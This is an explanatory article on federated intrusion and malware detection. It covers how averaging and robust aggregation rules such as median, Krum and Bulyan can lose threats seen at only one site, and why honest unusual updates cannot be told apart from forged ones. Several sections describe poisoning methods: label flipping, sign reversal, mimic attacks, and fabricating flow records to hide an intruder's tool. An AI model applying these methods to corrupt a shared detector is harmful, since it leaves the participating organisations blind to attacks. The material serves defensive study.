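# Telling honest but unusual sites from malicious ones in federated intrusion and malware detection

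## How security federations work and why honest sites differ

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic or computer activity for signs of attack, and a malware detector checks files and programs for signs of malware. Many current systems learn from examples. Analysts label past traffic as benign or as some kind of attack, and a training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. Federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets several organisations train one such model together while each keeps its own data. A server coordinates the participants, called sites, each of which may be a company, a branch network or a single device.

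### One round of training

Busnel and Lavaur's *Federated Learning and Network Security* divides each round of training into five steps. The server sends the current model to the sites. Each site trains it further on its own traffic, which the server never sees. The sites then send back either their new parameters or an update, which is the change from the old parameters. The server combines what it receives into a new shared model. Finally, it sends that model out, and the next round begins. In large federations, the server picks only some of the sites for each round.

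The standard way of combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, $\Delta_i$ for the update of site $i$, and $|D_i|$ for the number of training examples that site $i$ holds. With $n$ sites taking part,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|D_j|}\,\Delta_i$$

so each update counts in proportion to the data behind it.

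Suppose ten federated sites train a detector for network flows. A flow records one connection's duration, its protocol, and the number of bytes and packets sent each way. All ten sites have seen port scans and floods of junk traffic, but only site 7 has recorded a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm is therefore a single-site threat. If every site holds 100,000 flows, each update has a weight of one tenth. Suppose that recognising the worm requires one parameter to rise by 1, and that training raises it by 1 at site 7 but leaves it unchanged at the other nine sites. The shared parameter then rises by 0.1. If site 7 is a small firm with only 10,000 flows, its weight is 10,000 out of 910,000, about 1.1 per cent, and the parameter rises by 0.011. Later rounds can raise it further unless training at the other nine sites pulls it back down, which may well happen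 if the worm's traffic looks anything like their benign traffic.

Pooling all the flows on one machine would avoid the averaging, but organisations are reluctant to hand over their traffic. Bertoli, Pereira Junior and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing intrusion detection for heterogeneous networks*, point out that sharing traffic can expose trade secrets and operational habits to competitors and attackers. Hernández-Ramos, Karopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Intrusion Detection based on Federated Learning*, a review of 104 works, likewise treat the need to share traffic as the privacy problem that federation is meant to ease. Pooling also uses bandwidth. But a single organisation rarely has enough labelled data to train a good detector, and it has none for attacks it has not yet suffered, so the nine sites without the worm stand to gain most from site 7.

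Security federations of this kind are usually "cross-silo", meaning they consist of a modest number of organisations, each with a sizeable dataset and reliable machines. A "cross-device" federation may have thousands or millions of small participants. Busnel and Lavaur note that organisations in a cross-silo federation often differ markedly in their aims and data.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose the ten sites test their shared model on 100,000 flows, of which 95,000 are benign, 4,900 come from floods and scans, and 100 come from the worm. The model flags every flood and scan, misses every worm flow, and raises 475 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of flows it classifies correctly, is 99.4 per cent. Flagging every worm flow as well would raise its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

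Recall is the share of attacks that the model flags, or TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of attacks it caught (true positives) and FN the number it missed (false negatives). Here it is 4,900 out of 5,000, or 98 per cent, which still looks good, but recall on the worm alone, the rare-class recall, is zero. The false positive rate is the share of benign flows that the model flags, or FP / (FP + TN), here 475 out of 95,000, or 0.5 per cent. Both numbers matter more in security than in most uses of machine learning because, as Bertoli and colleagues observe, one missed attack can compromise the whole system and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

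Researchers often combine these concerns in the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, TP / (TP + FP), and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not rise when a detector calls everything benign. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the separate classes, so the worm counts for as much as all the benign traffic. In the example, with three classes and all the false alarms going to floods and scans, macro-F1 is about 0.65, which is low enough to be a visible warning. But with thirteen classes, a complete failure on one of them lowers macro-F1 by at most 0.08, which is easy to overlook when the average is still respectable, so rare-class recall needs its own column.

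### Four kinds of honest difference

Machine-learning papers use the term "data heterogeneity" for differences between the sites' data, or call the data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Both terms cover situations that have little in common for someone examining a site's update.

Sites may hold different classes of traffic, as with the worm at site 7, and so may whole networks. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 from Australia and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from Canada, whose lists of attacks overlap only loosely, in denial of service. The Australian list includes worms, shellcode and backdoors, while the Canadian one has botnets and password guessing. The gap can be wider in federations of devices, where some sites may hold only attack traffic and others only normal traffic.

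Sites may also have different amounts of data, both in total and within each class. Among the four datasets that Bertoli and colleagues treated as sites, Bot-IoT holds 37.8 million flows, 99.6 per cent of them attacks, while UNSW-NB15 holds 2.4 million, 4 per cent of them attacks. Under FedAvg, Bot-IoT would have about sixteen times the weight of UNSW-NB15, and the shared model would learn to classify nearly everything as hostile.

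The same class can have different features at different sites. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, studied detectors for industrial devices and found that two of their best models relied heavily on broad categories of port number. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network's attack traffic as in a second network's, and 435 times as common as in a third's. Some differences between sites merely reflect the equipment used. A packet's time-to-live value starts at a default set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each hop, so it indicates what kind of machine sent the packet and from how far away. Atif and Ali explain that different machines produced the benign and the malicious traffic in UNSW-NB15. A model can therefore score well on that dataset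 by recognising the machine. A site that sends an update based on such a feature has done nothing wrong, but what its model has learned is useless to other sites.

Finally, sites may correctly put different labels on the same behaviour. At a firm that sells IT support, staff use a remote-administration tool all day, and the analysts label its traffic benign. At a bank that has never installed the tool, the same traffic is a good sign of an intruder, and the analysts label it an attack. Vulnerability scanners pose a similar problem, because many security teams routinely run them against their own networks. When Bertoli and colleagues examined their model's errors on the ToN-IoT dataset, 71 per cent of the misclassified flows were scanning attacks, most of them from machines that ran the scanners Nmap and Nessus. They suggest that traffic from a vulnerability scanner such as Nessus can be mistaken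 for benign traffic. More data does not resolve such disagreements. Unless the model's input includes a feature that distinguishes the sites, it will give the same traffic the same label everywhere, and that label will be wrong at some of them.

### A detector on someone else's network

If these differences were small, a detector trained at one organisation would work tolerably at another. Atif and Ali tested this with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They converted both networks' data to the same 29 features and drew equal numbers of benign and attack flows, so that differing attack rates could not explain the result. When trained and tested on the same network, the detector reached an F1 of 0.997 on the Australian traffic and 0.978 on the Canadian. When it was trained on the Australian traffic and tested on the Canadian, its F1 fell to 0.81. In the other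 direction, F1 fell to 0.07 and recall to 0.04, meaning the detector missed 96% of attacks. They suggest that because most Canadian attacks are high-volume floods and password guessing, a model trained on them relies on volume and misses quiet exploits. They did not break the results down by attack type, which would have tested this explanation.

Even the 0.81 is probably inflated, because Atif and Ali chose the 29 features by the score on that same transfer. With 36 features the F1 was 0.05, and with 32 it was 0.03, though performance on the home network hardly changed. They also tried a small language model, RoBERTa, which flagged 38,780 of 50,000 benign flows on the Canadian network. Its F1 there was still 0.66, but flagging every flow would score 0.67 on a test set that is half attacks.

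Other studies found similar results. Bertoli and colleagues trained anomaly detectors, which flag traffic that departs from the pattern they have learned, on one of four networks and tested them on the other three. Average F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52 for the best method, from 0.61 to 0.18 for a second and from 0.66 to 0.03 for a third, but rose from 0.35 to 0.41 for a fourth. Some of the decline may reflect the networks' very different shares of attack traffic. Hakim and colleagues found that switching from balanced test data to the natural proportions of attack and normal traffic could even reverse which of two unfamiliar networks looked harder. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest with 95 and 99.8 per cent accuracy on familiar networks did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

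Most of this evidence comes from laboratory testbeds, and artefacts like the time-to-live fingerprint may exaggerate how much two working companies differ. But real companies have their own equipment and their own attackers, so they probably differ outside the laboratory too. Federation can help a detector handle these differences, but it doesn't guarantee good results. A combined method that Bertoli and colleagues trained across all four networks reached an average F1 of 0.84, while a simpler model federated in the same way reached only about 0.5.

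### Seven algorithms, one missing attack

Doriguzzi-Corin, Sabel and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test to site 7's situation in *Federated Learning in the Wild*. They gave each of thirteen sites benign traffic and one type of distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target. The amount of data varied widely between sites. They then used seven federated algorithms to train a small neural network to separate benign from attack traffic, running each algorithm ten times with different random seeds. Of the thirteen attacks, only WebDDoS and Syn use TCP.

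| Algorithm | What it changes | F1, WebDDoS | F1, Syn | Mean F1, 13 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | baseline | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.897 |
| FedProx | penalises sites for moving far from the shared model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.815 |
| SCAFFOLD | corrects each site's training towards the common direction | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| FedALA | mixes each site's previous model into the new one before training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.814 |
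| DAFL | drops sites whose own accuracy is below a threshold | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.855 |
| FedSBS | picks sites by their expected contribution | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.877 |
| FLAD | gives more training to sites where the shared model does badly | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.984 |

Six of the seven final models detected essentially no WebDDoS traffic, yet their average scores were between 0.81 and 0.90. Nobody was attacking this federation, and ordinary model averaging was enough to cause the missed detections.

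The two TCP attacks, Syn and WebDDoS, were each present at only one site, yet FedAvg learned Syn almost perfectly and WebDDoS not at all. The Syn site had a large dataset, while the WebDDoS site had fewer examples than a single training batch of 1,024. Under the algorithms with a fixed amount of training, the WebDDoS site therefore took one small step per round while the others took many, and FedAvg then gave that step a tiny weight. A federation can apparently learn a threat seen at only one site if that site has plenty of data. A small firm with a newly discovered worm has little, so it faces the same two disadvantages as the WebDDoS site. Under DAFL, the WebDDoS site's model never reached the average because it kept falling short of the accuracy threshold.

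FLAD, the exception, has every site report how well the shared model does on its local data, and assigns extra training to sites where it does poorly. It also gives the sites' models equal weight when averaging them, regardless of how much data each site has. The WebDDoS site trained in 68 per cent of rounds, compared with an average of 39 per cent. A full run took about 15 minutes, compared with 8 for FedAvg. Doriguzzi-Corin is one of FLAD's designers, and FLAD's stopping rule set the number of rounds for all the methods, so an independent repetition would be welcome. The result also does not show how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from the equal weights. FLAD does not verify the accuracy that sites report, which was safe here because all thirteen sites were honest.

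### Poisoned updates

A malicious site, or an honest one that an attacker has broken into, can send an update made to harm the shared model. In the simplest method, label flipping, the attacker swaps labels in the local training data and then trains as usual. Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024) distinguish three kinds of flipping in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*. Marking benign traffic as attack produces false alarms, marking attacks as benign produces missed attacks, and swapping both aims to make the model wrong about everything.

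The attacker can also leave the training data unchanged and alter the update directly, for instance by reversing its sign, multiplying it or replacing it with arbitrary numbers. FedAvg does not limit the size of an update, a weakness that robust aggregation rules such as the median try to fix. Thein and colleagues tested FedAvg with 20 sites, 30 per cent of them malicious, and unevenly spread data. Flipping attack labels to benign cut accuracy from 0.99 to 0.93, and about 15 per cent of attacks passed as benign. Reversing the update's sign cut accuracy to 0.47, which a model would also score on that data by labelling everything an attack.

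Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack tries to make the model worse overall, perhaps to bury analysts in alerts until they stop reading them. A targeted attack tries to change the model's output for one class or pattern and leave the rest unchanged. To hide the worm at all ten sites, an attacker has to change the model's classification of only one in a thousand flows in the test set above, which would barely change its accuracy.

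## What an update can and cannot prove about its sender

For a single-site threat, a server cannot in general recognise a targeted attack from the update itself, because an honest site and a malicious one can send exactly the same update. Checking the shared model's accuracy is also unlikely to reveal the attack, because a targeted attack hardly changes it.

### Two worlds, one update

Suppose site 7's update teaches the shared model to flag bursts of short connections to port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing. Site 7 may be honest and have recorded a worm that spreads this way. Or there may be no worm, and site 7 may belong to a firm whose rivals run an inventory program that produces the same traffic. The firm wants to overwhelm their analysts with false alarms, so it fabricates the flow records that an honest site would have collected, labels them "worm" and trains on them as the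 protocol prescribes. If it uses the same starting model and training settings as the honest site, its update will be identical.

The shared model is then also the same in both worlds. The worlds differ only in whether the traffic it has learned to flag is hostile, and the parameters do not contain that information.

Any rule that uses only the updates therefore has the same input in both worlds and must give the same output. Randomising the rule doesn't help. If it accepts the update with probability $q$, it wrongly rejects the honest update with probability $1-q$ and wrongly accepts the malicious one with probability $q$, so the two error rates always add up to one. A defence that keeps 95 per cent of such honest updates also keeps 95 per cent of perfect forgeries. Halving the update's weight has the same problem, since it halves the influence of both the real worm and the invented one.

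Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) write in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, in federated learning generally, an update that looks "weird" may be an attack or a valuable source of specialised data, and the server cannot tell which. Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues raise the same problem in *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection* for defences that compare sites' contributions with one another.

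The argument holds only if an attacker can invent convincing data. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who train a generative network to replicate other participants' samples and then build poisoned updates from the result. According to the survey, this attack is hard to detect because the generated data is realistic. Intrusion data is probably easier to fake than images. A flow record is a short row of numbers, and the server never sees it. To fake data for a malware detector that learns from extracted features, the attacker doesn't need a program that runs.

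The same problem arises when a site teaches the model that some behaviour is benign. The update from the IT support firm, for instance, makes the shared model less suspicious of traffic from the firm's remote-administration tool. An intruder who plans to use the same tool inside a bank would want the same change, and could produce it by joining the federation, or breaking into a member, and labelling that traffic benign. If the update is rejected, the support firm keeps getting daily false alarms, but if it is accepted, the model may miss the intruder at the bank. Even proof that the firm is honest would not settle whether to accept the update, because an honest update still makes the bank less safe. Unlike a false report of a worm, a false benign label produces no alarms for anyone to investigate.

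### How many sites must agree

Agreement between sites gives the server more evidence. Let $f$ be the largest number of malicious sites the server must allow for, and suppose $k$ sites make the same claim in their updates, for instance that the port 445 traffic comes from a worm.

If $k \le f$, every one of those sites could be malicious, and the two-worlds argument applies to the whole group. If $k > f$, at most $f$ of them are malicious, so the claim has at least $k-f$ honest sources.

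With ten sites and $f = 2$, sites 7 and 8 could have invented the worm together. If site 3 also reports it, at least one of the three has really recorded the traffic and labelled it a worm, although the other two may be malicious. But malicious sites can also stay silent, so a real worm is certain to get three reports only if three honest sites have recorded it. A server that requires $f+1$ reports will therefore reject site 7's report until two more sites have recorded and reported the worm, by which time the warning has lost much of its value.

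An honest source can still be wrong. Its analysts may have mistaken a vulnerability scanner for an intruder, and three sites could make the same mistake if they all bought the same scanner. (An honest organisation counts towards $f$ if an intruder controls its machines.) Corroboration proves even less for claims that activity is benign, because three honest firms may all use the remote-administration tool, and its traffic will still mean an intrusion at the bank. The server also has to work out that the three sites are making the same claim, and the parameters they send aren't labelled with the threat they describe, such as a worm.

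Choosing $f$ requires a judgement about the membership. P V and colleagues describe Sybil attacks, in which one attacker or a small group takes part under several identities. If anyone can register a site, an attacker can create $f+1$ of them. Contracts between known companies make this harder, but three subsidiaries whose servers share one administrator should count as one source, because anyone who steals that administrator's password controls all three.

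### Redundancy as the price of exactness

The count $f+1$ also appears in the theory of optimisation with unreliable participants. In that theory, a Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, alone or in collusion with others. Each site $i$ has a loss function $L_i(w)$, which measures how badly a detector with parameters $w$ performs on that site's data. The server must find the $w$ that minimises the total loss of the honest sites, without knowing which sites are honest.

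Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, found exactly when this is possible. Their condition, now usually called 2f-redundancy, is that for every two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$ of $n-2f$ sites,

$$\emptyset \neq \bigcap_{i \in S_1} \arg\min_w L_i(w) = \bigcap_{i \in S_2} \arg\min_w L_i(w)$$

where $\arg\min_w L_i(w)$ is the set of parameters at which site $i$'s loss is lowest. In words, any $n-2f$ sites have at least one detector that is best for all of them at once, and every such group has the same best detectors. Gupta and Vaidya assume that fewer than half the sites are Byzantine, that the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) and differentiable, and that the total loss of any group of sites has a minimum. Under those assumptions, an algorithm can find the honest optimum despite $f$ Byzantine sites if and only if the condition holds.

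With ten sites and $f=2$, the condition applies to every group of six sites. Any group that excludes site 7 has no worm in its data. A detector that misses the worm can be as good as any other for that group, but it isn't the best for site 7. The condition fails, so no algorithm can guarantee the honest optimum.

In the ideal case, where one model can fit every site's data, every group of six sites must include one with the worm. No more than five sites may therefore lack it, so at least five must have it, or $2f+1$ in general. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) gives the condition for the honest sites alone. If eight sites are honest and every six of them must include one with the worm, then at least three must have it, which is $f+1$. The counts agree, because if two of five sites with the worm are malicious, three honest ones are left.

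Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, relax the goal of exact recovery and ask only for parameters within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best ones for any $n-f$ honest sites. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee this only if dropping up to $f$ sites from any group of $n-f$ moves the group's best parameters by at most $\varepsilon$. To prove this, they construct two scenarios that look identical to the server but have different honest sites, and the proof does not need differentiable losses. When the condition holds, they can guarantee a distance of $2\varepsilon$, but they acknowledge that their procedure requires too much computation to be practical. In a detector, however, $\varepsilon$ is a distance between parameters, and a model that flags the worm may be only a short distance from one that misses it.

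### A floor under the error

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the two-worlds argument into a lower bound on the honest sites' average loss. Let $\delta$ be the share of sites that may be malicious. A site's gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and a site training on its own data steps the opposite way. Let $\zeta^2$ be an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest site's gradient and the honest average, so that a large $\zeta^2$ means the honest sites pull the model in very different directions. Finally, $\mu$ is the least curvature of the loss functions. For any algorithm, there are loss functions within these limits for which the expected loss exceeds the honest optimum by at least

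$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". More rounds of training can't bring it lower.

To apply their construction to the worm, let one parameter $w$ control how fully the detector recognises it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Nine sites have the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at $w=0$. Site 7 reports the loss $w^2/2 - w$, which is lowest at $w=1$. If site 7 is honest, the average loss over the ten sites is $w^2/2 - 0.1w$, which is lowest at $w=0.1$. If it is malicious, only the other nine sites count and the best value is 0. The server has to choose one value without knowing whether site 7 is honest. Choosing 0.05 minimises the worst-case excess loss, which is 0.00125 in either case. In this example $\delta$ and $\zeta^2$ are both 0.1 and $\mu$ is 1, so $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$ is 0.01 and the unavoidable excess loss is an eighth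 of that.

An excess loss of 0.00125 looks harmless mainly because of how the loss is measured. The theory's target is the lowest average loss across the honest sites, and meeting it is not enough to preserve the model's ability to detect a rare threat. A server that knew site 7 was honest and reached the target exactly would set $w$ to 0.1, a tenth of the way to recognising the worm. Ordinary federated averaging gives the same result when all ten sites hold equal amounts of data. In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, ordinary averaging failed on the WebDDoS traffic even with no attacker present.

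Karimireddy and colleagues also show that their bound can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest site's data perfectly. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the optimum, so honest updates become more alike as training goes on, and an attacker who keeps sending large updates is easier to spot. If few enough sites are malicious, the algorithm can converge to the exact optimum. They expect most realistic deep-learning settings to meet this condition, but the support firm and the bank don't, because their data conflict unless some input feature distinguishes them. The worm doesn't conflict with any site's data, so a large model could fit it. But site 7 may be the only honest site still sending large updates after the others have finished learning, which would make it look like an attacker.

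### The breakdown point

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a condition that covers both kinds of disagreement. Write $H$ for the set of honest sites, $L_H$ for their average loss and $\nabla$ for the gradient. For every setting $w$ of the parameters, they require

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L_H(w)\|^2$$

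$G$ allows for disagreement that remains even at the honest optimum, such as that between the support firm and the bank. $B$ allows for disagreement that grows with the average gradient, which reflects how much the honest sites collectively still have to learn.

They assume $G>0$, fewer than half the sites Byzantine, and an honest average loss that is smooth and strongly convex with curvature at least $\mu$. An algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

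$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

The fraction $1/(2+B^2)$ is the breakdown point, the share of malicious sites at which every guarantee disappears. It equals one half when $B$ is zero and falls as $B$ grows.

To apply this to the worm, suppose $k$ of the $h$ honest sites have the worm and the model has already learned everything else. Those $k$ sites all have the same gradient $g$, and the other honest gradients are zero. The honest average is $(k/h)g$, and the average squared distance from it is $(k/h)(1-k/h)\|g\|^2$. With $G$ close to zero, $B^2$ must be at least $h/k - 1$. Substituting this into the breakdown formula, with $n = h+f$, gives $f < k$, so the worm must be at $f+1$ or more honest sites, as in the corroboration rule. For eight honest sites and two malicious ones, the formula gives the following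 values.

| Honest sites with the worm | Smallest $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Two malicious sites in ten | Error floor, in units of $G^2/8\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | below it | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | below it | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.27 | below it | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.20 | at it | no guarantee |
| 1 | 7 | 0.11 | above it | no guarantee |

These are worst-case limits, and $G$ and $B$ can be traded against each other. If the worm's gradient is never very large, a server can assume a bigger $G$ and a smaller $B$, which restores a guarantee but with a higher error floor. That floor may be more than the worm adds to the average loss, in which case a detector that ignores the worm satisfies the guarantee. In practice, the server won't know either number. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) criticises the usual analyses for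 imposing $G$ and $B$ in advance without relating them to the sites' data.

Guessing $f$ too high as a precaution also raises the error floor. According to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025), a server that prepares for $\hat f \ge f$ malicious sites has an error floor of order $\hat f G^2/(n-f-\hat f)$. If one site in ten is malicious, raising the guess from one in ten to four in ten increases that expression from $0.125\,G^2$ to $0.8\,G^2$.

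Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment resembling a federation in which each threat appears at only one site. Ten honest sites each held images of just one handwritten digit, and between one and nine malicious sites sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four robust aggregation rules they tried failed consistently once more than a quarter of the sites were malicious, well short of one half. By the same arithmetic as for the worm, one attacker could be enough to remove the guarantee for a digit that only one site holds. The rules probably tolerated more attackers than that because reversing the sign is a crude attack that doesn't disguise the gradients as honest ones.

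### Evidence from outside the updates

The two-worlds argument applies only to a server that has nothing but the updates. If the server can get samples of the worm from site 7, it may be able to tell the two worlds apart, because a working program is much harder to invent than a row of numbers.

The sender's identity helps less. A hospital that has signed a contract and can be sued is less likely to poison a detector than an anonymous account, so the server can reasonably give it more benefit of the doubt. But poisoning is still possible, and the server would extend the same trust to an intruder inside the hospital's network. A site's history has similar limits. Lavaur and colleagues propose reputation scores that follow a site's behaviour over many rounds, but a patient attacker can behave well until it chooses to attack, and an honest newcomer that reports a worm in its first week has no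 record to support it.

Testing an update on other organisations' data can expose some lies. If site 7 has labelled a rival's inventory program as a worm, the updated model will raise alarms on the rival's ordinary traffic. But a lack of alarms proves little, because sites that have never seen the program can't tell whether it is a worm or harmless.

Sites can also do without a single shared model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), they share most of the network while each keeps its own final layer. The paper's error bound has no permanent term for differences between the sites' models. This approach could suit the support firm and the bank, which need opposite answers for the same traffic. It helps less with the worm, because whatever site 7 learns in its private layer doesn't reach the nine organisations that needed the warning.

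### An attacker who has to look honest

An attacker who relies on the two-worlds argument can send only updates that an honest site might have sent. That rules out the crudest attacks, such as reversing the sign of an update or multiplying it by a thousand. In Thein and colleagues' experiment, reversing the sign of updates reduced accuracy far more than honest training on relabelled attacks did.

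*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) considers attackers who can change labels but must otherwise train honestly. When the sites' data differs enough, the plain average is order-optimal, meaning that no other rule can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. Robust rules did not always beat it in the paper's experiments. If a federation could somehow restrict its attackers to label poisoning, it might do better without a robust rule that also suppresses honest updates about rare threats.

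But that result concerns overall learning error, which may not matter to an attacker with a narrow aim. An intruder who wants remote-administration traffic to pass as benign only needs to send the update an honest support firm would send. Even the milder relabelling in Thein and colleagues' test made the detector classify some attacks as benign.

An attacker can even do damage by copying an honest update. In the "mimic" attack designed by Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious site copies the update of the same honest site. They tested it on handwritten digits with 25 sites, five of them malicious. When the sites' data was similar, all the aggregation rules stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. When the data differed between sites, the plain average still reached 92.7 per cent, but taking the median of each parameter gave 64.3 per cent. Krum, a rule that picks the single update closest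 to its neighbours, fell to 37.3 per cent. The five copies and the original form a cluster of six identical updates, which Krum's selection rule favours.

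## What robust averaging does to a rare threat

Federated averaging does not limit the size of updates, so robust aggregation rules cap the influence of any single site. The cap also applies to honest sites, and when only one site has data on a threat, the cap often reduces that site's influence to zero.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan

Yin and colleagues proposed two of the most common rules in 2018. Both handle each parameter of the model separately. Write $\Delta_{i,j}$ for the change that site $i$ sends for parameter $j$. The coordinate-wise median is the middle of the $n$ values,

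$$\mathrm{Med}_j = \mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,j}, \dots, \Delta_{n,j}\}$$

or the average of the two middle ones when $n$ is even. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values from the smallest, $\Delta_{(1),j}$, to the largest, $\Delta_{(n),j}$, drops $c$ of them at each end and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{Trim}_j = \frac{1}{n-2c}\sum_{i=c+1}^{n-c}\Delta_{(i),j}$$

To withstand $f$ malicious sites, the server needs $c \ge f$, since all of them may push the same way.

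Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. For each site $i$, the server finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to $\Delta_i$ and computes a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{k \in N_i}\|\Delta_i - \Delta_k\|^2$$

The server uses the update with the lowest score as the shared update and discards the other $n-1$. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

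Bulyan combines both approaches. The server runs Krum repeatedly, moving the selected update to a shortlist each time, until the shortlist holds $n-2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n-4f$ shortlisted values closest to their median. Bulyan's guarantee requires at least $4f+3$ sites, so a federation of ten can tolerate only one malicious site.

According to *Spectral Sentinel* (2025), Krum degrades significantly when the sites' data differ, and a successor that repeatedly filters outliers still rejects legitimate updates from unusual data.

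In their basic forms, these rules count every site equally, however much data it holds. That removes one handicap of the small firm with the worm, whose update had a weight of about 1 per cent under federated averaging. But it also removes the only advantage a lone site could have, which is the extra weight that comes from holding a lot of data. In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, plain averaging learned the Syn attack from a single site, apparently because that site had so much data. Under a median, the same site would have counted as just one of thirteen.

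### Site 7 under each rule

For the detector to recognise the worm, one parameter must rise from 0 to 1. Site 7 sends 1 and the other nine sites send 0, so the mean is 0.1. The two middle values in sorted order are both 0, so the median is 0. Trimming even one value from each end removes the 1, so the trimmed mean is also 0. With $f=2$, Krum scores each update by its distances to its six nearest neighbours. An ordinary update has eight identical neighbours and scores 0. Site 7's update is at distance 1 from all the others and scores 6, so Krum picks an ordinary update.

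Now suppose three sites have recorded the worm, and the server trims two values at each end. It drops two zeros and two ones, leaving five zeros and a single 1. Their average is 1/6, compared with a plain mean of 0.3.

| Sites reporting the worm, of ten | Mean | Trimmed mean, $c=2$ | Median | Krum, $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
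| 4 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

With $c=f$, the trimmed mean lets a change through once $f+1$ sites report it, the same number as in the corroboration argument. The median and Krum are much stricter, and in effect require a majority of sites to report it. The trimmed mean also has a limit that isn't shown in the table, which is that reports count together only if they move the same parameters in the same direction. If the worm looks different on three networks, each site may change different parameters, and the server will trim all three changes as outliers.

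A result of 0 is far worse than a small positive one because training runs for many rounds. Suppose that in each round site 7 sends whatever change is still missing, and that training elsewhere doesn't pull the parameter back. Plain averaging closes a tenth of the gap each round, so after ten rounds the parameter reaches $1-0.9^{10}$, or 0.65. With three reporting sites and two values trimmed at each end, it reaches 0.84 in ten rounds. Under the median, it is still 0 after a thousand rounds, even with four reporting sites.

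Real updates are never exactly zero, but site 7 still has little effect on the median. Suppose the other nine sites send values spread evenly from −0.04 to 0.04. Adding site 7's value moves the median from 0 to 0.005, and it would do the same if site 7 sent 1,000, because the scatter among the other sites' values limits how far one site can move the median.

The problem is worse when a detector has a separate output for each type of attack, as many do. The nine sites without the worm have only examples of other things, so their training lowers the worm output a little. If each of them sends −0.05 and site 7 sends 1, the mean is still positive, at 0.055, but the median is −0.05. With the median, the shared model becomes less likely to report the worm, even though one site had good examples of it.

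Krum's effect on site 7 is harder to predict because it depends on how the worm's contribution compares with the ordinary scatter across the whole model. If two ordinary updates typically differ by a squared distance of 50, an extra 1 from the worm hardly affects site 7's score, and Krum may sometimes select site 7's update. The shared model would then take on the worm's change in full. If the worm alters many parameters, Krum will almost never select site 7's update, and the federation will also lose whatever site 7 had learned about floods and scans.

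### Honest sites with unusual data

An early experiment with images showed the second outcome. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier across 200 sites, with ten taking part in each round. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the standard training images did not include, and divided them between an attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest sites. They counted whose updates each defence accepted. Krum never selected an update from any site with Southwest images, honest or not. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of those ten honest sites took part in the same round.

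In a second test, Wang and colleagues spread the standard images evenly across 90 sites and gave one honest site 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. An attacker took part in fifty consecutive rounds. Krum kept out the attacker, but it also rejected the honest site, and the shared model did poorly on WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned to recognise WOW planes but also learned the attacker's false label.

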